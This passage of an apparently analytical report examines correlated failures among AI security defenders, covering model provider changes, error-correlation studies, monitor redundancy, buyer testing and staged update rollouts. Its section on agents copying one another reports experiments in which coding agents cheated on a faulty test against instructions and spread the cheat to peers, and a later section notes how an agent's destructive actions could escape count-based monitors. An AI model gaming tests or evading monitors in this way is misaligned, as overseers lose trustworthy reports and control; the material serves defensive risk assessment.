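
### Changes made by the model provider

Many vendors rent a foundation model that runs on the provider's computers. When an ordinary software component changes, developers can see a new version number and decide when to adopt the new version. But a rented model may change without a new version number, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out. The change then reaches every vendor that rents the model.

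In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. One fault sent requests to servers configured for a different purpose. It affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first and 16% in the worst hour. A user's later requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had far more trouble than others. Anthropic normally tries changes on a small group first, but its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

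Customers who used the model through other companies' clouds had much less trouble. The affected share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two vendors that use the same model may therefore have very different exposure to a fault in the provider's servers, although they share any flaw in the model itself.

A provider can also withdraw a model altogether. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality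 in real time. Fable 5 became generally available again on 1 July.

More than a hundred technology and security executives protested that the U.S. order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A security adviser quoted in IANS's *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026) warned that if five or six of a company's software suppliers use the same model, a single suspension affects all of them.

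The suspension is good evidence of how quickly a model can become unavailable, but weaker evidence of how that would affect defenders in daily use. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Bloomberg Government describes much of the interrupted security work as experimental. Anthropic's other models kept running, which gave vendors that could switch an alternative. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers these risks from an insurer's perspective, counts reliance on a few providers as a single point of failure but notes that each provider offers several families of models, which fail in different ways.

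Fable 5 also returned with a stricter filter against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic said the filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding, and that a less capable model, Opus 4.8, would answer the requests the filter blocked. Anthropic notifies users when this happens, but a vendor whose defender used Fable 5 to find flaws or write patches could still have received some answers from a model it had never tested for the job.

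Customers and vendors could do more to watch for unannounced changes to rented models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that outsiders rarely monitor for such changes, and it describes a method that can detect even a single step of extra training. The method uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which only some providers reveal.

### Agents that copy one another

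A shared memory like CrowdStrike's could also pass one agent's wrong decision to agents at other customers, even if the model has not changed. The closest experimental evidence comes from programming. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models, with about four-fifths of the agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code specially to pass the tests and told them to report a task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if its code passed the faulty test.

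Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' code, labeled as accepted or rejected by the system. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer in one experiment rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents and planting one cheater in each. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

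Seeing an accepted cheat had a mixed effect on later tasks. Of the agents that had seen one, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The gap nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it. Results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one.

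These results do not show how often defenders would copy a bad decision. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, rather than defending computers, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Defenders at different organizations also do not normally see one another's work unless the vendor connects them. The results still justify listing a shared memory as a dependency and asking how the vendor corrects it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had overturned a decision to accept a cheat, copying fell only from 96% to 68%.

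Copying spreads from agent to agent, so a vendor could stop it from passing between customers by keeping their records separate. But each customer would then lose what agents had learned from other customers' records.

### What uniformity offers an attacker

An attacker looks for the cases a defender gets wrong and deliberately uses them, so a defender's average accuracy does little to predict how it will perform against an attacker. A trick that evades one copy of a defender should work on the other copies, and it may work on competing products too. Ghanem cites research by Demontis and colleagues showing that inputs designed to fool one model also fool others, to the extent that the models share structure.

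Attackers can also target what the defenders depend on. False information in a training set, threat-intelligence feed or shared memory can mislead every defender that uses it. A compromised update pipeline is more dangerous, because customers' machines accept what arrives through it and defenders have extensive powers over those machines. The inventory should therefore record who can change each shared component, as well as who relies on it.

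Uniformity also helps an attacker who wants to trick the defenders into acting wrongly. If defenders at many hospitals cut off the same supplier of medical software, the hospitals could lose a service they need even though nobody had broken into their computers.

### Three hospitals with three vendors

Hospitals A, B and C each buy an AI defender from a different vendor, and their contracts don't show what the defenders have in common. An inventory shows that the defenders at A and B both use foundation model M, while the one at C uses model N. A's vendor rents M directly from its provider, and B's vendor rents it through a cloud company. All three hospitals use the same login service, which also controls access to the defenders' consoles.

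| Fault | A | B | C | Hospitals exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's vendor sends out a content update that crashes computers | Yes | No | No | One |
| B's vendor gives the model faulty instructions | No | Yes | No | One |
| The provider's own servers garble answers from M, but the cloud company's do not | Yes | No | No | One |
| M mistakes a new, legitimate update for medical scanners for an attack | Yes | Yes | No | Two |
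| The provider withdraws M, and neither vendor has a replacement ready | Yes | Yes | No | Two |
| M and N have both learned the same error from public data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Three |
| The login service fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Three |

Suppose A plans to send its emergency patients to B whenever its own computers fail. The plan works if A's vendor sends out a bad update, but it may fail if M misjudges the scanner update, because B could lose its scanners on the same morning. C would be a better partner. Moving to B's vendor would not protect A from M's errors, because A would still be using M.

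The shared login service is a problem whichever partner A chooses. If it fails, the defenders may continue to block attacks. But if it fails just after M has isolated the scanners at A and B, staff there cannot open the consoles to reconnect them unless their hospital has kept an emergency account that works without the login service.

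## Measuring how likely defenders are to fail together

The hospitals' inventory lists the faults that could strike two of them at once, but not how often to expect them. For crashes and outages, adding the failure rates of the shared parts gives a rough estimate. Suppose hospitals A and B share a login service that fails one day in 1,000 and a model that becomes unavailable one day in 2,000. Both hospitals will then be without a working defender on about 1.5 days in 1,000, or once every 22 months, however reliable their other parts are. Errors of judgement are harder to estimate, because two defenders with no shared parts may still make the same ones.

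### What correlation changes

Suppose that each of n organizations has the same probability p of losing its defender on a given day. The average number of failures is np, whether or not the organizations have anything in common. Correlation changes how far the number strays from that average, which statisticians measure by the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). If every pair of organizations has correlation r, where 0 means no link and 1 means that the two always fail together, the variance of the number failing is

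np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent failures. The brackets add the correlation of each organization with the n − 1 others, so even a weak correlation matters in a large group. For 100 organizations that each fail on 1% of days, the figures are:

| Correlation | Average number failing | Variance | Standard deviation (square root of the variance) |
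|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 9.9 |

With no correlation, ten or more of the 100 organizations would fail on the same day about once in 13 million days. With a correlation of 1, all 100 fail on one day in 100, and none fail on the other 99. Each organization has the same number of bad days either way, so a buyer who looks only at its own record sees no difference. Those who need the other organizations to be working do notice, such as an ambulance crew looking for an open hospital, or an insurer with 100 claims on one morning.

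Groups of organizations with the same average correlation between failures can have very different worst days. Suppose the 100 organizations are customers of ten unrelated vendors, ten to each, and all of a vendor's customers fail together on 1% of days. Now suppose instead that each has its own vendor, but all 100 depend on one component and their failures are otherwise independent. With suitable numbers, each organization fails on 1% of days and the average correlation is 0.09 in both cases. Yet all 100 fail at once about every three years in the second case and practically never in the first. The inventory is therefore still necessary, and incident records can't replace it, because a full year of records from the second case would have about a 70% chance of containing no total failure.

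### How often two defenders miss the same attack

Defenders that share nothing can still miss the same attacks, because some attacks are hard for any defender to recognize. Ghanem takes the mathematics for this from Eckhardt and Lee, who wrote about separately developed versions of a program. The effect they predicted later appeared in experiments with such programs.

For each possible attack x, let a(x) be the probability that defender A misses it and b(x) the probability that B does. If the two decide separately, both miss that attack with probability a(x) × b(x). Averaging over all the attacks that organizations actually face gives

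joint miss rate = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b.

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks. Multiplying the two defenders' miss rates omits this covariance.

Suppose 10% of attacks are hard. Each defender misses half of the hard ones and 1% of the rest, so each misses 5.9% of attacks overall.

| | Hard attacks (10% of the total) | Other attacks (90%) | All attacks |
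|---|---|---|---|
| One defender misses | 50% | 1% | 5.9% |
| Both miss, from multiplying the overall rates | | | 0.35% |
| Both miss, if they decide separately | 25% | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| Both miss, if they are identical | 50% | 1% | 5.9% |

Multiplying the two defenders' overall miss rates underestimates their joint miss rate by a factor of seven, even though they have no component in common. Ghanem calls this factor the coincident-failure ratio, which he defines for one AI that writes code and another that checks it. For two defenders, it is the observed joint miss rate divided by the product of the individual miss rates. A ratio of 1 means the misses are independent. Here the ratio is 7.2, because B misses 43% of the attacks that get past A, compared with 5.9% of all attacks. The ratio can also fall below 1 if each defender is good at catching attacks the other often misses.

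A high ratio doesn't prove that two defenders share a model, because it can also arise when some attacks are hard for both. The evidence of sharing is in the hard attacks, where two separate defenders would both miss the same attack 25% of the time and two identical ones 50%. The ratio also depends on the mix of attacks. If half of all attacks were hard, the ratio for the separate defenders would drop to 1.9 even though their joint miss rate would rise to 12.5%, so a buyer needs to see both figures.

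### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Several studies have compared the errors of different AI models on exam questions, CVs and forecasts. These studies can show whether models tend to make errors together, but not how often two defenders would fail together, because none of them tested defenders on live attacks.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used three datasets in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Two came from public leaderboards. One contains the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face, and the other contains the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm. For the third, they had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description.

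When both models in a pair got a leaderboard question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, where random choice would give 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. In the CV ratings, the amounts by which two models differed from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair from different companies.

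Models from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies, and on Helm accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a company. A buyer who picks the two best models from two providers may therefore get less variety than expected. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Comparing errors can therefore reveal possible undocumented dependencies.

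Agreement between wrong answers is only indirect evidence of how likely defenders are to fail together. A defender that labels each case "attack" or "harmless" can be wrong in only one way, so two defenders that are both wrong about a case always agree. The relevant measure is how often both are wrong about the same case.

A simulation by Kim and colleagues is closer to the case of many organizations. Up to 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, but with the AI models about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so this figure includes shared correct rejections as well as shared errors.

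Goel and colleagues (2025), whose work Kim and colleagues describe, used a measure that corrects for accuracy and includes the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Joint failures need not increase, though, because better models make fewer mistakes. Two identical defenders that each missed 2% of attacks would have a joint miss rate of 2%, lower than the 2.5% for the separate pair in the example above.

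The highest error correlations come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the result.

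These correlations are much weaker evidence than they look. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Both models' errors on a question contain the same outcome, which pushes the correlation up even if the forecasts are unrelated. If two people each made random forecasts around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for questions whose outcomes split evenly, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86.

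Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found less sign of shared gaps in knowledge. Ali gave 24 models the same 500 multiple-choice questions four times, moving the correct answer to a different letter each time. After adjusting for model skill and question difficulty, the largest remaining pattern was a preference for certain letters. This pattern depended on one small model, which chose "A" in 81% of its replies when the options were in their original order. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four orders, a borderline effect remained, which seemed to come mainly from that small model and from near-duplicates such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

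This result is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's, because Ali's baseline already includes the difficulty of the questions. It suggests that part of the agreement in multiple-choice studies comes from the test format. But Ali's method could easily miss a moderate shared weakness. In simulations with a second skill half as strong as general ability, it detected that skill only about a fifth of the time.

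Ali also looked at repeated runs of a single model. Its errors on different questions were unrelated when each answer had its own random seed, but they clustered when all the questions in a run shared a seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A vendor's standard instructions might similarly cause an AI defender's errors to cluster.

Asking one model the same question many times does not replace checking with an independent source. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers to each question in each run. Agreement among the 50 answers only weakly predicted correctness, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and nearly half of those answers were wrong. In a smaller exploratory check, the two smaller of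 three Claude models chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than expected by chance.

Together, the studies make it a poor default to assume that AI defenders from different vendors fail independently. They don't provide a value of r that a buyer could use in the variance formula.

### Why more copies of one monitor add little

A vendor might try to catch an AI defender's errors by averaging the readings of several AI monitors that watch the same activity. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) works out what this achieves when the monitors share a foundation model. Both authors work in the US Federal Reserve System, but they call the paper preliminary and say the views are their own.

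If each monitor's reading has an error variance of s², and the errors of any two monitors have correlation r, the average of N readings has the variance

s²[(1 − r)/N + r].

This is the formula for the number of failing organizations, rewritten for an average instead of a total. As N grows, the first term in the brackets approaches zero and the second stays the same. If r were 0.3, five monitors would cut the variance to 44% of its original value and 100 monitors would cut it to 31%, but no number of monitors could bring it below 30%. Four independent monitors would cut it to 25%.

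This limit applies to the noise in the combined reading and doesn't mean that a fixed amount of harm goes undetected. Nagaraj and Lee call it "a floored rate, not undetectability". The monitors can still detect an attack of the kind they all detect poorly, but adding copies stops speeding up detection. More copies do help with attacks outside the shared weakness.

Complete blindness instead occurs when no monitor records the fact that matters. In their example, every monitor counts an AI agent's destructive operations, but none checks what they destroy. The agent could switch from deleting scratch files to deleting the main code without changing the count, so adding more counters would not reveal the change.

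The result assumes that all the monitors are equally noisy, that every pair has the same correlation, r, and that someone averages their readings. Nagaraj and Lee choose the value of r for illustration rather than estimating it from real monitors. Their simulations agree with the formula, which confirms the algebra but does not show that the formula describes any actual product.

They apply similar reasoning to the harm that a whole population of AI agents causes. In their example, each agent's independent errors cause 0.15 units of harm on average. A shared fault occurs 3% of the time and, when it does, adds one unit of harm per agent. Average harm per agent is therefore 0.18 units. To measure how severe the worst cases are, they average the worst 5% of outcomes, a measure that banks call expected shortfall.

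Without the shared fault, adding agents brings this measure down towards the ordinary average of 0.15, because the agents' separate errors even out. With the fault, which strikes in 3% of outcomes, the worst 5% include all of those cases. Three-fifths of the worst outcomes therefore carry the extra unit, and the measure levels off at 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, more than four times the average harm, where adding agents can't lower it further. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the shared fault is independent of the agents' own errors, but the reason for the limit doesn't depend on the particular values.

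Agents that don't share a model might also fail together if they react to one another. Nagaraj and Lee assume that agents follow their peers more closely under stress, and show that this alone makes the worst outcomes harder to reduce by averaging across agents. The early evidence they cite for this assumption is mixed. In one experiment, language models followed the crowd less than financial professionals had.

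So far the shared fault has been an accident with a fixed probability. But an attacker gains more from a weakness in a shared model when more organizations use it. In Nagaraj and Lee's version with an attacker, the probability of an attack therefore rises with the number of users, and so does the harm in the worst 5% of outcomes. They also argue that past incidents are misleading here because most attackers want money and choose easier targets, so the record contains little about the rare attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible.

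### A test that a buyer can run

A buyer who wants to know how often two particular defenders fail together will have to test them. Ghanem suggests estimating the coincident-failure ratio on cases with known flaws. For defenders, the equivalent is seeded attacks, which are safe imitations that the testers plant themselves. The test also needs harmless look-alikes, because two defenders may wrongly block the same legitimate activity. It could run as follows:

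1. Record each defender's product version, model version, instructions and settings. Set both to audit mode.
2. Write the attacks with invented details, since a defender may already have a signature for a published attack. Ten renamed copies of one attack count as roughly one case. Sort the attacks into hard and ordinary beforehand, for example by whether a third product misses them.
3. Collect look-alikes from real work, such as a supplier's change of web address, a large overnight transfer of scans or an administrator's remote repair script.
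4. Run every case through both defenders in separate copies of the same environment. Use a random order and clear the agents' memory between cases. Run some cases twice, to see how often each defender disagrees with itself.
5. Mark the verdicts against what the testers planted. An AI model should not do the marking, because Kim and colleagues found that AI judges accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves.
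6. For attacks and look-alikes separately, count the cases in which both defenders were wrong, only one was, or neither was. Calculate the joint error rate and the ratio for the whole set, and compare hard attacks with ordinary ones.

The number of cases depends on the question. The first three rows below use the miss rates from the worked example.

| Question | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Do the defenders miss the same attacks more often than chance? | About 200 attacks |
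| What is their joint miss rate, to within one percentage point? | About 940 attacks |
| Is one pair's joint miss rate (2.5%) lower than another's (4%)? | About 2,200 attacks for each pair |
| Do both wrongly act on fewer than 0.1% of look-alikes? | About 3,000 look-alikes, with no joint error |

A test of 200 attacks would produce, on average, fewer than one joint miss if the defenders failed independently and five at the true rate in the example. Three or more joint misses would be good evidence of correlation, and at that true rate the test would find at least three almost 90% of the time. The other questions need more cases because joint errors are rare even when they are much more common than they would be by chance.

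Testers can save effort by including more hard attacks than an organization would normally face. With 500 hard and 500 ordinary attacks, the margin of error in the example falls from about one percentage point to 0.4. Testers must then weight the results by the real share of hard attacks, and if they get that share wrong, their estimate of the joint miss rate will be wrong too.

Few hospitals could write 1,000 test attacks, but a group of buyers or an industry body could write one set and share the results. It would have to keep the attacks secret, or vendors could tune their products to pass the test.

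To imitate an attacker who keeps trying until something works, testers can alter attacks until defender A misses them and then try the same attacks on defender B. A random sample of attacks doesn't cover this case. Forty of these altered attacks are enough to estimate, to within about 15 percentage points, what share also get past B. If most do, an attacker who has found a way into one organization probably has a way into the other.

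The results apply only to the versions and settings tested, so the buyer should keep about 200 of the attacks in reserve and rerun them after each change it learns of. It should also rerun them at regular intervals, in case there were changes it didn't hear about.

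## Releasing updates in stages

A buyer's tests cover only one version of a defender, and the vendor may change it the same day. The main protection against a faulty change is a staged rollout, in which the vendor releases the change to successively larger groups of machines and checks the results before each step. Staging reduces the blast radius, which is the number of machines or organizations that one fault can harm, but it doesn't make faults rarer. If CrowdStrike had first sent its July 2024 update to 5,000 machines and stopped when they crashed, the fault would have hit 5,000 machines instead of about 8.5 million.

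Before their outages, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare released new versions of their programs in stages, but not changes to detection rules and settings. Both companies now release these changes in stages too.

### The steps in order

The vendor first runs the change on the same software its customers use. CrowdStrike now does this with every new detection rule. Its automated tests also try a specific value, not just a wildcard, in each field of a template. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), joint guidance from the American agencies CISA and the FBI and Australia's ACSC, adds that vendors should deliberately try to make a release fail before it fails at a customer.

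The vendor's own staff then use the change. At Microsoft, this group includes hundreds of thousands of employees and millions of devices, according to the company's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment*.

Next, the vendor releases the change to a canary group, a small set of customers' machines that receives it first, so that any faults appear there before the wider release. If the defender runs in the vendor's cloud, the vendor can instead send a small share of customers' traffic through the new version.

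The vendor then waits. CrowdStrike calls this wait "bake-in time" and repeats it after each step. The wait has to be long enough for a fault to appear. The July 2024 fault appeared quickly, so a short wait would have been enough. A fault that appears only when a machine restarts, or when the payroll program runs at the end of the month, needs a longer wait.

During the wait, software compares the canary group's health with limits the vendor set in advance. CrowdStrike looks for crashes, slow machines and sudden jumps in false alarms. Machines that go silent should also count as failures, because a crashed machine often can't report its crash. A sudden drop in alerts is also worth checking, because it may mean the new version has stopped recognizing some attacks.

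If the checks pass, the change goes to a larger group, and the vendor waits and checks again. If they fail, software should stop the release and restore the previous version without waiting for a person. The July 2024 update spread so fast that a ten-minute discussion would have let it crash another million machines.

In spring 2026, Cloudflare finished building Snapstone, a system for these last steps. Engineers bundle a change to settings or data into a package, and Snapstone releases it gradually, monitors the network and reverses the change if something goes wrong. Before Snapstone, each team had to arrange this for itself, and many did not. The team responsible for a service decides which measurements count as failure and how long to wait (Cloudflare, *Code Orange*, 2025).

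Cloudflare also changed its software to keep using the last good file when it cannot read a new one. If there is no good file, the software lets traffic through without the bot check. Cloudflare says the faulty file of November 2025 would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. The claim is plausible because the file caused visible errors within minutes.

Finally, customers should have some control over when they receive updates. CrowdStrike now lets them choose where and when new detection rules arrive. Microsoft suggests that customers put less valuable machines in the early groups and critical servers in the late ones. A customer's settings must cover every route by which updates arrive, and those routes can change. In May 2026 Microsoft began delivering some Defender updates separately from the monthly Windows updates, so organizations that install updates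 by hand had to add a package to their routine, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026).

Customers can also wait too long. Some stay one or two versions behind on principle, and CISA, the FBI and the ACSC warn that this leaves known flaws unpatched. The agencies would rather have vendors make releases reliable enough that customers see no need to wait.

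### What Microsoft requires of other vendors

Microsoft can press other vendors to follow these steps because their defenders run on Windows. Vendors in its Microsoft Virus Initiative must release updates to successive groups of devices, with monitoring, and test their incident response plans, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). CrowdStrike says it meets all the new requirements.

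David Weston, who runs operating-system security at Microsoft, said about a year after the CrowdStrike outage that dozens of vendors had complied and others were still working on it. He told the trade magazine CRN that a vendor that cannot comply loses its membership and the access that comes with it (*Microsoft OS Security Exec Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices*).

The published requirements do not specify how large the first group must be or how long the vendor must wait. Members also need a yearly certificate from an independent laboratory, but the tests Microsoft lists for it measure how well a product protects against malicious software, not how carefully the vendor releases updates.

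One member, the security company WatchGuard, describes how it complies in *Microsoft AMDR*. Its procedure has two rounds of internal and pilot testing, then a release to the company itself and a small group of customers, and then general release. A failed test blocks the next step. WatchGuard does not say how many customers are in the small group or how long it waits. A buyer should ask its vendor for both numbers and for a list of the changes that skip the procedure.

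### How large the canary group must be

Suppose that a fault shows on a share q of all machines, and that the vendor picks n machines at random for its canary group. Each machine has a probability of 1 − q of showing nothing, so the probability that at least one of them reveals the fault is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of machines on which the fault shows | 100 canary machines | 1,000 | 5,000 | Machines needed for a 95% chance |
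|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 99.3% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 39% | about 30,000 |

As a rule of thumb, the last column is about 3 divided by q. Faults that affect 0.1% of machines are worth this effort because a vendor with 10 million machines would lose 10,000 of them.

These figures assume that one affected machine is enough for the vendor to notice. That is true if the defender's own code appears in the crash report, but many symptoms also have ordinary causes. Suppose that 0.2% of machines crash on a normal day. A canary group of 5,000 then has about 10 crashes a day, and a fault that crashes 0.1% of machines adds five. Chance alone would produce 15 or more crashes about one day in 12, so the vendor could easily dismiss the increase. With 18,000 machines, the fault would raise the expected number from 36 to 54,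 a total that chance alone would reach only about one day in 300.

The formula is also valid only if the vendor chose the machines at random from all those that will get the change. A canary group of any size will miss the fault if it contains no machine of the kind that fails. McAfee had this problem in 2010, when its tests did not include the version of Windows that its update disabled. Weston requires a good mixture of machines because a vendor may otherwise make "false assumptions" about location or hardware.

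Machines from one company also tend to have the same settings, so 5,000 of them provide much less information than 5,000 from many companies. Suppose a fault affects every machine at one company in 50. A canary group with 1,000 machines from each of five companies would include an affected company only about 10% of the time, while a group with 25 machines from each of 200 companies would include one 98% of the time.

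Vendors have good reason to choose an unrepresentative group, because they want to do as little harm as possible. For one of its main services, Cloudflare sends changes to customers on its free plan first. This protects its most important customers, but a fault in a feature that only paying customers use would not show in that group. Hospitals and airlines are also unlikely to volunteer for early updates, although their unusual equipment makes them more likely to have unusual faults. A vendor can reduce the problem by including each important kind of machine in the canary group, such as a few spare workstations at several hospitals. CISA, the FBI and the ACSC suggest varying operating systems, hardware brands, firmware, network speeds and geography.

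### What waiting costs

The main objection to staged rollouts is that customers who are still waiting for a detection rule have no protection against the attack it detects. Whether staging is worthwhile depends on which loss is larger. A vendor should stage a release if

chance of a serious fault × loss if the fault reaches everyone × share of that loss that staging prevents

is greater than

attack losses per hour without the update × average delay in hours.

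The next table uses invented numbers to show how the comparison works. In this example, a fault that reaches every customer costs $5 billion in total. A slow rollout delays updates by an average of 12 hours and prevents 95% of that loss, while a fast one delays them by an average of one hour and prevents 90%. An urgent rule is ten times as likely to be faulty as a non-urgent one because people write it in a hurry.

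| | Routine rule, slow rollout | Urgent rule, slow rollout | Urgent rule, fast rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected outage loss avoided | $475,000 | $4.75 million | $4.5 million |
| Attack losses per hour of delay | $10,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Attack losses during the delay | $120,000 | $6 million | $500,000 |
| Net benefit of staging | $355,000 | −$1.25 million | $4 million |

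With these numbers, a slow rollout suits the routine rule but not the urgent one. A fast rollout of the urgent rule is still much better than sending it to everyone at once, even if urgent rules aren't especially unreliable. The one-hour rollout would do as well as an immediate release if only one urgent rule in 9,000 had a serious fault. It would stop being worthwhile if attack losses exceeded $4.5 million an hour.

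System administrators have long faced a similar choice about when to install patches. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, advised installing a patch once the expected harm from a break-in reaches the expected harm from a faulty patch. The first rises as attackers learn about the flaw, and the second falls as other users try the patch without trouble. Of 112 patches from 1999 to 2001, vendors later revised or withdrew 20. For half of those 20, nobody announced the problem for more than 17 days. Beattie and colleagues recommended installing patches either 10 or 30 days after release.

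The exact waiting times are too old to rely on, but two of the study's observations still apply. Beattie and colleagues note in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. A patch becomes safer with age only because somebody else has installed it, so if all customers wait 10 days, they will all discover any fault together on the eleventh. A canary group solves this because it is chosen in advance to install updates first. They also found that three of the 19 corrected patches were themselves faulty, which is a reason to stage corrections too.

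Recent figures support waiting for most patches and hurrying with a few. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck that the French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026. But attacks on those few flaws start early. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth puts the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, which presumably means that attacks begin, on average, a week before the flaw becomes public. Evidence that attackers are already using a flaw is therefore a better reason to hurry than a high severity rating.

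Staging a patch carries a risk that staging a detection rule mostly avoids. Attackers can compare the patched program with the old one to find the flaw, and Google has reported that attackers now use AI models for this, according to the Associated Press. Once the first canary machine receives a patch, attackers may therefore discover the flaw while everyone else is still waiting for the fix. Before releasing the patch, a vendor can partly reduce this risk by sending out a rule that detects attempts to exploit the flaw.

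### Separate speeds for urgent and routine changes

Microsoft already releases Defender updates at two speeds. It tests monthly updates to the program and its kernel components for weeks, then releases them in stages. Detection updates can go out several times a day, too often for that procedure, so Microsoft releases them in faster stages, and they never change anything in the Windows kernel. Microsoft says it can correct a bad detection update through its cloud within minutes.

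Keeping detection data out of the kernel makes crashes less likely but does not prevent wrong actions like those McAfee's software took in 2010 and Microsoft's took in 2023. Weston told CRN that a bad antivirus signature could delete a system file without any kernel access.

A vendor with three release speeds might start with the times below and adjust them as it learns how quickly faults in its updates appear. These times are suggestions and have not been shown by measurement to be optimal.

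| | New program, model or instructions | Routine detection rules | Rules against an attack in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the real software | Full set of tests | Every rule | Every rule |
| Wait after the canary group | Several days | One hour | Ten minutes |
| Time to reach everyone | Two to four weeks | One day | One to two hours |
| Automatic rollback | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who may choose this speed | Release team | Release team | A named senior engineer, with a written reason |

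Urgent releases need the most supervision, because people make them when they are short of time and least likely to notice a mistake. Less than three weeks after its November 2025 outage, Cloudflare hurried to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. As part of that work, it changed one of its internal security tools, and the change reached the whole network within seconds. About 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare failed for about 25 minutes. The company later concluded that changes almost never need to be instant.

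Staff also have an incentive to call ordinary changes urgent, since the urgent route is quicker and less work. Vendors should count how often they use that route and review each use afterwards. If a third of releases go out that way, the slower procedure protects customers much less than it appears to. An urgent rule can also stay in audit mode until it has passed the canary group.

### The outages of November 2026

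Hurried patches for AI-found flaws may have caused some of the outages of November 2026, though the evidence varies from case to case. If they did, that week was an example of what happens when many organizations use the urgent route at the same time.

| Date | Organization | Cause it gave | Evidence of a hurried patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | Hidden defect that appeared under heavy load | None in the official account |
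| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Malfunction in its network | None in the official account |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | Unnamed sources and a senator's office |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update | None in the official account |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled routine maintenance | The director of national intelligence, on the record |

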